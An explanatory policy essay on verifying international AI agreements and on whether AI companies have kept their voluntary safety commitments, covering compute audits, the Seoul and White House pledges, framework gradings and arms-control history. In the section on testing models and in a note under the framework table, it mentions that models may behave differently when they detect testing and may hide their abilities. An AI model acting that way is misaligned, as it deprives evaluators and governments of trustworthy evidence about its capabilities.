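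Researchers disagree about how soon verification could support a treaty. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Governments would have to install special monitoring hardware and build at least one data centre that both sides trusted, where they could run checks without revealing secrets. Even then, detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be very hard to verify. Governments can already verify agreements to pool resources and, within political limits, agreements to share knowledge of AI's risks.

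Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term. They think that verifying many agreements is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, because inspectors with enough access can make up for missing technology. The two studies differ mainly in what they assume about politics. Scher and Thiergart imagine governments so alarmed that they open their data centres, while the Oxford team deliberately assumes that armies and spies will use AI for secret work that the treaty will also have to cover. The Oxford team also assumes that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss, and that algorithms may improve quickly.

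Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues describe three complementary kinds of verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. These categories fit the methods above fairly well. Inspections and interviews are forms of oversight, re-running jobs and cryptography provide proof, and secure chips and network taps are infrastructure. They write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) had already identified verification as a promising subject for joint work.

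### Capabilities and safeguards

Testing another country's model involves problems that counting its chips does not. The tester has to be sure that the company has supplied the right model, and the company has to be sure that the tester will not steal it.

Some chips have a feature called confidential computing that is meant to solve both problems. The two sides first agree on a testing program. The developer then supplies the encrypted model, the tester supplies encrypted questions, and the chip decrypts them only for that program. The chip attaches a digital signature to the result, showing which program produced it. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. A similar signature could later show that the developer was deploying the model it had submitted for testing. But the arrangement depends on the chip being secure, and a government has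 far more resources for breaking into one than an ordinary hacker does.

Even a perfectly secure test can mislead, because models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. No number of tests can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since testers may have missed a question that would reveal it.

Outsiders can partly check a model's safeguards. Anyone can ask a released model for help with a weapon and see whether it refuses, but the company might recognise the tester's account and treat it differently. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues for tamper-evident records of which model a company ran, what tools the model used and what it did. Such records could show that a company's filters were running all month, but not that the filters would stop the next skilled attacker or that nobody was running a stolen copy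 of the model elsewhere.

### Internal use, staff and research

When a company keeps a model for itself, outsiders have no public version to test, so they depend on access to the company's chips or its people. Monitoring the chips would catch heavy use but could miss light use that falls within the margin of error. In the audit of 10,000 chips, the missing 4% equals about 400 chips working all month, enough to run many copies of a finished model. Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, but they acknowledge that smaller uses of a frontier model may also be dangerous.

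Commitments about how people work are even harder to verify. A safety framework might require managers to read the test results before approving a release. Inspectors could find a signed form, but only the people involved would know whether anyone read the results. A new training method can fit on a memory stick or in a researcher's head, so checking compliance with the research ban in MIRI's draft would depend almost entirely on interviews, informers and spies.

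Large AI projects are harder to keep secret because they involve so many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini. But a government could choose a small, loyal team for a secret project, and if AI did more of the research, fewer people would be in a position to report it.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 data centres, 20 of which are cheating, and their check catches 90% of cheats but wrongly flags 5% of honest sites. It will flag 18 of the 20 cheats and 49 of the 980 honest sites, so a government that treated every alarm as a violation would be wrong about 73% of the time.

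A second check of the flagged sites would help a lot if it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first check's. It would flag about 16 of the cheats again and only two or three of the honest sites, so about 87% of the remaining alarms would be real. But the inspectors would miss four cheats instead of two. In practice the mistakes would often be related, because an unusual but innocent research project might look suspicious both on a power meter and in the network traffic.

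Baker and colleagues suggest responding to an ambiguous result in steps, first asking for an explanation, then investigating, and only later demanding closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown. Each step is reasonable, but 49 honest sites would have to reveal more about themselves to show they had complied.

### When inspection reveals too much

Some governments would fear those inspections more than the accusation. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. Inspectors have to see enough to tell whether a country is cheating, but what they see may also show its rival how to attack it. Two governments might both want to limit a weapon and still fail to agree, because the least access that would satisfy one is more than the other can safely allow.

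*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to AI, beginning with the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963. Scientists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The governments had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

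The problem is worst when forbidden and permitted activities look alike and happen in the same place. A missile silo has one purpose, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Daley puts AI somewhere between the two. A large data centre is easy to recognise, but the same chips may serve both a company's customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

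The difficulty of verification depends on what inspectors need to see. Baker and colleagues consider a list of data centres much less sensitive than a model's weights or training code, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Chip counts are therefore easier for states to accept than most other checks, and they are also easier to carry out.

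Supporters of verification reply that technology can let a country prove a claim without revealing the secret information behind it. An article in Lawfare explains how one country could run an agreed program on its private data and show another country only the result and evidence that the first country used the right program and data. Confidential computing and cryptographic proofs both work roughly this way.

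Daley thinks this helps but doesn't remove the problem. A long series of simple reports could still reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how often its chips break down. A rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. A government that worries about this will release less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then use that doubt to demand more access, which renews the dispute over how much to disclose. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

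To slow this cycle, Daley wants engineers to measure how much information each method leaks before negotiators commit to one. He also starts with a modest agreement in which the United States and China would tell each other about large training runs without limiting them. Even that would appeal only to countries that did not expect a small lead to bring lasting dominance, because a country in the lead that did expect this would prefer to keep its training runs secret.

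### Biological and nuclear weapons

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a government can hide a very large project. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but got their first detailed account from inside Biopreparat only in 1989, when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

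Other countries had no inspectors to send, and although they could complain to the UN Security Council, the Soviet Union had a veto there. Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without reliably catching cheats. Coe and Vaynman's argument fits this case well, although Daley notes that a dispute over export controls also hurt the talks.

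The Soviet case should also lower expectations that whistleblowers will expose violations. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, far more than any company has listed as contributors to a model, and it stayed largely secret for about fifteen years. Most AI researchers can leave their country or speak to a journalist more easily than Soviet scientists could, but a government that wanted to break an AI treaty would probably use people who lacked those freedoms.

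Nuclear inspectors had more access than outsiders have to AI development, and they still missed a major programme. Before 1991 the IAEA mainly checked that nuclear material was where governments had declared it to be. Iraq passed these inspections while secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors regularly visited. In the terms used for AI verification, the agency was checking declared activities and had little chance of finding undeclared ones.

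After the Gulf War exposed the programme, governments strengthened the system with the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA approved in 1997. It gives inspectors more information, access to more places at short notice, and the right to take environmental samples. A cloth wiped across a surface can pick up particles of enriched uranium years after the work has stopped. AI inspectors have no equivalent, because a chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same as any other once someone has erased its memory. The protocol applies only to countries that accept it, and Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

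Accurate inspections may not settle a dispute, as happened later with Iraq. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and found no such programme either. Daley cites the historian Nancy Gallagher's work on nuclear verification to make a similar point, that scientists can estimate how likely inspectors are to catch a cheat, but politicians decide whether that likelihood is high enough.

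*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that, with enough preparation, verifying AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips would be no harder than the verification governments have managed in nuclear arms control. Governments would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up an incomplete inspection system early, with the legal authority to fill its gaps quickly if political support grew.

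### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think such preparation is misguided. They consider meaningful verification almost impossible against a hostile government. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with "no inspectable change in inventory". (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the part of the article that contains this argument, and that they edited it.)

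Dodge and Hochberg also expect an agreement to bind the United States more than China, because American courts would enforce it against American companies while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own members ignored it. They argue that Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union broke arms control treaties, while the democracies mostly kept their agreements. China is behind in both models and chips, so it would gain if the United States slowed down and China secretly did not. Dodge and Hochberg would rather hold China back through American and allied control of chips, manufacturing equipment and expertise, an advantage they think could last five to ten years.

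Their point about inventory is a strong objection to rules on how people use AI, but a weaker one to rules on training. They list GPU-hours, the time that AI chips spend working, among the things inspectors cannot monitor, but compute accounting is supposed to measure that. Baker and colleagues would check the code, the data and the model itself rather than guess the model's purpose from the building. Nobody has shown that this works against a determined government, but that doesn't mean there is nothing to inspect.

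The export controls in Dodge and Hochberg's alternative need verification too. They give examples of restricted chips reaching China, including a case in which Singapore charged three men with misrepresenting where servers were going. They also cite at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. If inspectors cannot keep track of chips, export controls will be as easy to evade as a treaty would be.

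The warning about unequal compliance is harder to answer. Verification is meant to expose cheating, but exposure achieves little if nothing happens afterwards. The amount of cheating inspectors would miss also matters, because an open society would probably find it harder to run a secret project than China would.

Demand for verification tools is growing inside the AI industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government to prepare for international coordination on the pace of automated AI research. IFP, an American think tank, reports this call and recommends that Washington use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of what inspectors might check: that chips are only running models, not training them, that a model in use has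 passed certain tests, or that training follows an agreed plan.

Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in the answer. Its pilot system covers a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing methods on its own racks while a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes both the failures and the successes. These trials will provide better evidence than either side has now, but testing a rack in a cooperative laboratory is very different from inspecting a data centre whose owner is trying to deceive the inspectors.

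### Whether national design avoids the problem

National design seems to make much of this verification unnecessary, since each government would inspect its own companies. A domestic regulator can demand access that a rival country's inspectors would never get, and it could use many of the same tools.

But other governments would then have only the regulator's word. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) finds company reports insufficient, and a regulator's word is no better a substitute for outside verification. If Britain reports six weeks of testing and China reports eight, nobody outside can tell which country tested more thoroughly. Pledge and review relies on such comparisons to embarrass countries that lag behind and to spread good methods, so unverifiable pledges undermine it just as they would undermine a common rule.

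The missing evidence matters less for measures a government would take anyway, such as stopping its own models from helping terrorists. But a government needs some assurance about its rivals before it holds back a model that could give it an advantage, whether under a treaty or its own pledge. A common rule that nobody can check may be more dangerous in that situation, because a government that believes the others are complying could give up an advantage for nothing.

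National design can also make verification more expensive. Amodo notes that some tools can check several kinds of claim while others work for only one. If ten governments each define a training run or a safety test differently, engineers may have to build and defend ten versions of the same check.

Governments could set their own limits and still agree on how to record the evidence. One might require approval for training above 10^25 FLOP and another only above 10^26. If both counted chips and logged chip-hours the same way, the same inspectors could check both limits, and each government could see how much stricter one limit was than the other.

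## Whether AI companies have kept the commitments they wrote themselves

Governments have hardly begun to write their own AI safety pledges, so the closest test of national design in AI so far is the promises that AI companies have made to governments since 2023. The companies set many of the terms themselves, and researchers have since compared the promises with what the companies did.

### The Seoul commitments

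In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which works much like pledge and review. Each company sets its own thresholds for when a severe risk would become intolerable, and publishes a safety framework with those thresholds and its plans for staying below them. It may change its approach later, but it must tell the public and give reasons. Each company also promises not to develop or release a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds.

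Review of the commitments is much weaker than review under the Paris climate agreement. Companies promise to be open about how they carry out the commitments, unless that would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. The text doesn't require anyone to examine the frameworks on a fixed schedule, and it has no penalties. Non-profit groups and academics have done most of the reviewing on their own initiative.

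Governments already had some reason to be cautious about such promises. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four major developers agreed to let testers examine models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's testing institute pre-release access.

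The Seoul signatories had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so the promise to publish one required nothing new of them. The other nine published theirs after signing. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft did so in the last days before the Paris summit, so the deadline probably had some effect.

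Six signatories had published nothing that counted as a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* treats two others as partial cases: IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

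### Twelve frameworks with different definitions

The frameworks cover similar subjects, but many leave out something that a reader would need in order to compare them. METR counted how many of the 12 include each of the main elements:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some oversight of whether the company follows its policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
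| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The last row matters because models sometimes hide their abilities during tests.

Companies that set thresholds for the same danger define them differently. In the versions METR compared, Anthropic's first threshold for biological and similar weapons applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI asked whether a model gave novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compared the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI. Cohere's framework mostly covered other risks, such as malware and illegal discrimination. Two companies could therefore test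 the same model, report their results honestly, and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

Governments that wrote their own pledges would probably have the same trouble. The companies at least work in one industry, hire from the same pool of researchers and can read one another's frameworks.

### The Chinese commitments

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first signatories of the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found the two texts so similar that one had probably inspired the other. Both include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and promise openness about what models can and cannot do.

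The Chinese text has more on the security of data and infrastructure, and a specific line on open-source models. But unlike the Seoul commitments, it does not centre on thresholds that a company must not cross. Singer suggests that Beijing was trying to encourage the AI industry at the time and may have seen red lines as too restrictive.

The Chinese government was also more closely involved in its companies' commitments than Western governments were in theirs. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced the commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the same ministry organised them. Earlier work by that alliance had become the basis for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A voluntary pledge in China may therefore be an early version of a common rule for Chinese companies.

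*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese companies that had by then signed the Seoul commitments had published a framework. Chinese law does require registration and testing, but foreigners cannot read the results.

### Scoring the promises made to the White House

The most detailed comparison of promises with behaviour covers an earlier set of commitments. In July 2023, seven companies made eight promises to President Biden's White House, on subjects such as testing models, protecting their weights and labelling AI-generated images. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in 2024. All 16 accepted the same list, so the list was closer to common rules than the Seoul commitments are, but its wording was loose enough for each company to decide what it meant.

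*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping their wording. Two researchers independently answered every question for every company, 480 answers in all, using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest with colleagues.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple did worst with 13%. The companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but half of them made no such content and got the points automatically. The eight that did make it averaged 84%. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average across all the companies was 17% and 11 scored zero. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

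Every company had published information about what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Companies seem to have kept promises more often when doing so served their own interests. The study cannot show whether the promises changed companies' behaviour, and it recommends that future commitments require companies to explain this.

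A zero means that researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not that they found evidence it broke one. A company might guard its weights very well and keep its methods secret for security. But at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three questions on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

### Grading the safety frameworks

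Two more recent studies graded the frameworks themselves. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) judged the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work with SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but the scale is demanding and aviation has had decades to develop its practices. A fairer comparison may be with what AI companies have already achieved. A company that had adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

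That gap is a problem for the argument that pledges help good methods spread, because the frameworks are public and most of the companies had at least ten months to copy one another. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes safety decisions and who checks them, even though companies could have borrowed those practices from older industries without any new science. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

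Stelling and colleagues also found that the frameworks' wording often makes it impossible to tell whether a company has kept its promise. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" just where a company would have to do something expensive, such as pausing development. None scored above 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. The study graded only the documents, so a company that behaved better or worse than its framework would get the same score.

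The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also covers conduct. Seven experts graded nine companies from A to F, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The panel included Robert Trager and Zeng Yi, who had each led work on the mixed designs for an international agreement.

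On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. xAI received a D, Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Signing the Seoul commitments did not reliably predict a higher grade, since Mistral, which had signed, scored below Alibaba, which had not.

The panel found that outside testing was rarely independent, partly because developers sometimes pay the testers. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it reported that the testing finished after a period of broad use inside the company. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and must assume official statements are true, so its grades also depend on disclosure. Experts with different priorities might have weighted the evidence differently.

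### Reporting under the Hiroshima process

The G7 tried to make companies' reports easier to compare. In 2023 its Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire based on it. Developers describe how they identify risks, test and secure their systems, and label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes their answers. Every company gets the same questions, but companies choose whether to take part and which measures to describe.

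In September 2025, the OECD reviewed the answers of the twenty organisations that had reported by then, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. It found that larger technology companies tended to describe more advanced testing, and that tools for tracing AI-generated content were still at an early stage in most organisations. The review relied on the companies' own accounts and did not grade them.

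A shared questionnaire solves one problem with the Seoul frameworks, because readers can find each company's answer to the same question. But one company might answer a question about testing with the number of testers and how many weeks they had, while another might answer with a paragraph about its values. To make the answers comparable, the OECD would have to ask every company for the same facts, and someone would have to check them.

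### The retreat from promises to pause

The most important promises in the frameworks are about stopping, because stopping sets a company back more than other safety measures do. Several companies have weakened those promises. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of it. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under the new policy, it would consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors were doing.

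Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It also pointed out that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to regulate. The company kept other commitments, including outside reviews of its risk reports.

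The AI Safety Index reviewers thought the change had damaged frameworks across the industry. They found that OpenAI's framework also allows adjustments in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had in effect abandoned its earlier pledges to pause, and that Meta had weakened its own framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

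On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. They accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. Four months earlier, Tegmark's institute had ranked Anthropic first, but with an overall grade of only C+, so the two judgements are compatible.

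Anthropic's argument has some force, and it is essentially the case for common rules. But a promise to stop only if others stop has a serious weakness. If four companies each wait for the other three, none will pause, and each will still be keeping its policy. They would need a way to agree on when to stop and to check that everyone had done so.

The critics are right that the old promise was worth more to outsiders because it did not depend on anyone else. But Anthropic could withdraw it by publishing a new version. The Seoul commitments allow companies to revise their promises if they explain the changes, so only the risk of embarrassment discouraged them from weakening those promises, and that was not enough. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining why.

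Companies can still slow down without a binding promise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed in an essay on 30 November that the company had recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. Outsiders had no pledge they could use to judge whether six weeks was long enough.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026 the American government moved some way from promises companies set themselves towards common requirements. On 29 September President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred term for AI in general. Six American companies signed it. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though later reports name xAI's parent company, SpaceX, instead of xAI.

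The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Trump then set up a task force to follow up the Accord. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the Accord's four central goals. By 31 December each company must have set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hired an outside auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal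 controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The fourth goal, reviews by company boards, also has a January date (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Under the Seoul commitments, each company chose its own form of oversight, and most chose one without independent auditors. All six signatories of the Accord have the same four tasks and deadlines, so anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

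The Accord's requirements mainly cover who checks a model, while companies still set the limits on what it may do. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own framework without assessing whether the framework was any good. Each company also hires its own auditor. Companies hire their financial auditors too, but those auditors work to legal standards and can lose their licences. The minimum standards could fill part of this gap if they specify what auditors must see and which tests they must run. None of the four deadlines is for publishing the auditors' findings, so other governments may learn only that audits took place.

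The Accord is also a common rule within a single country. It reduces the advantage OpenAI might gain by skipping a check that Google carries out, but it does nothing about DeepSeek or Mistral.

### Developers ask for binding limits

Four weeks before the first deadline, several developers called for much stronger rules than the Accord. *AI leaders beg* reported that the heads of three leading laboratories spoke out within hours of one another on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

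Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators based inside the companies. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and suggested giving the government power to block training or a release. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

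Amodei's proposals would be binding law in one country, while the other two calls are for limits that companies or countries would share. Their supporters have not agreed on the details. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI had each supported the option of a pause, but only if developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. According to the Future of Life Institute, those proposals did not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

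David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Large developers can spread the fixed cost of audits and evaluators over one family of models that earns billions, which a start-up cannot do. Sacks added that the plan would not work for the many small models that businesses customise for their own use.

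The cost argument is sound, but how much it matters depends on which companies the rule covers. A $5 million audit would barely affect a company that spends $1 billion on a model, but a company that spends $1 million could not continue. A compute threshold could exempt the smaller company, but it would also exempt some dangerous models, since people can download a small model and remove its safeguards. A new company trying to compete at the frontier would still have to pay for the audit, which would help the companies already there.

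Sacks's objection would also apply to a treaty. Governments without a leading developer might suspect that the United States and China were writing rules to protect their own companies. China already suspects this of some Western proposals. Small countries could reasonably ask for help paying for audits, as developing countries did for replacing CFCs.

The companies' record also gives some reason to wait until they support a specific law before relying on their general support for limits. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing California's AI safety law, SB 53, and for changing its position on an Illinois law within a month. They considered Anthropic's engagement with legislation generally positive. A company can sincerely want every developer to face limits and still oppose the specific limits a legislature is about to adopt.

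### How much companies reveal about governments

Some of the problems with company pledges would probably recur with national pledges. Companies' promises to stop became conditional on what their rivals did, and competitive pressure would be at least as strong between the United States and China.

The evidence on whether pledges change behaviour is weaker, because the companies chose to sign and, as with the climate pledges, nobody knows what they would have done without them.

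Congress could require both OpenAI and Anthropic to run a test, but neither company can make the other run it. California's SB 53 lets large developers write their own frameworks but requires them to publish and follow those frameworks. A violation can cost up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as one. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery. In its survey response to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI had reported no written policy of its own that required it to notify any outside body.

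The institute found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. The laws may not have caused all the improvement, but the timing suggests that companies do more when a regulator will soon review their work. Under national design, governments might therefore achieve more than the poor record of voluntary promises implies, provided they used their legal powers at home.

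No regulator oversees the United States or China the way California oversees OpenAI, so none can hold a state to account for writing a weak pledge or quietly weakening a strong one. But governments usually find it harder than companies to change course unnoticed. Anthropic could replace its pause commitment by posting a new document, whereas a country must give a year's notice to leave the Paris Agreement.

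## What makes governments comply

Governments keep many of their international promises even though no world police force makes them. Since the early 1990s, scholars have debated why. An AI agreement should emphasize clear rules and technical help if most breaches are accidental, but it needs penalties that someone can impose on the United States and China if governments cheat whenever they benefit from it.

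### Breaches that nobody planned

The American lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes are the best-known members of the management school. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments seldom decide to break a treaty. They don't have to sign treaties they dislike, and they often spend years negotiating terms they can accept. Officials then tend to follow the rules routinely, because it would take too much work to keep reassessing whether compliance is worthwhile. Most also think a country should keep its word.

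On this account, most breaches have ordinary causes. Some governments are unable to do what they promised. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had submitted the full reports on CFC use that the treaty required. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to collect the figures. A country with no AI testing institute might fail to report on its developers for the same reason. Some promised changes also take years, so a country can look like a violator while it is still working towards compliance.

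Unclear rules are another cause of non-compliance. The 1972 treaty on missile defences restricted tests of "components" but left room to argue about what counted as one. In the 1980s the US Defense Department had a legal unit check each planned test against detailed internal rules. Chayes and Chayes think the unit applied the rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret and often depended on features of the equipment that outsiders couldn't see, so the United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests judged in the same way. An AI agreement could easily produce a similar dispute. A government might sincerely certify that its secret military model was below a capability limit, using a definition that no other government had read.

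Chayes and Chayes don't expect perfect compliance. American drivers commonly go about ten miles an hour over the speed limit, and the police usually let them. Treaties can survive some rule-breaking too, though governments tolerate less of it when their security is at stake. To improve compliance, the management school recommends clearer rules, better ways to settle disputes, money and training for governments that need them, and more openness about what each government is doing.

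Patient discussion helped resolve a Soviet breach of the missile defence treaty, which required early-warning radars to stand near a country's borders and face outwards. The Soviet Union built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Siberia, and claimed that it tracked objects in space. After years of argument, Soviet officials admitted the breach and agreed to get rid of the radar. The treaty stayed in force throughout. But the United States had also tied progress on future arms agreements to the outcome, so the Soviet Union had something to lose by refusing. And nobody disputed that the radar existed, whereas another country might never find a forbidden AI model.

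The claim that governments usually comply is hard to test. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that it is an assumption, because nobody can count every time a government kept a promise, which would include cases such as Iraq not invading Turkey. They do cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two centuries of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which there was serious doubt about whether to honour an inconvenient commitment.

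### Why a good record can mislead

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that governments generally comply with treaties. They think this is because most treaties require little.

Governments' good record of keeping treaties doesn't show that they would keep a more demanding promise without penalties, because they choose what to promise and rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break. "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" illustrates the problem with school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the orchestras in her district. She attends concerts there and in a district with no cuts, hears few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier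 music.

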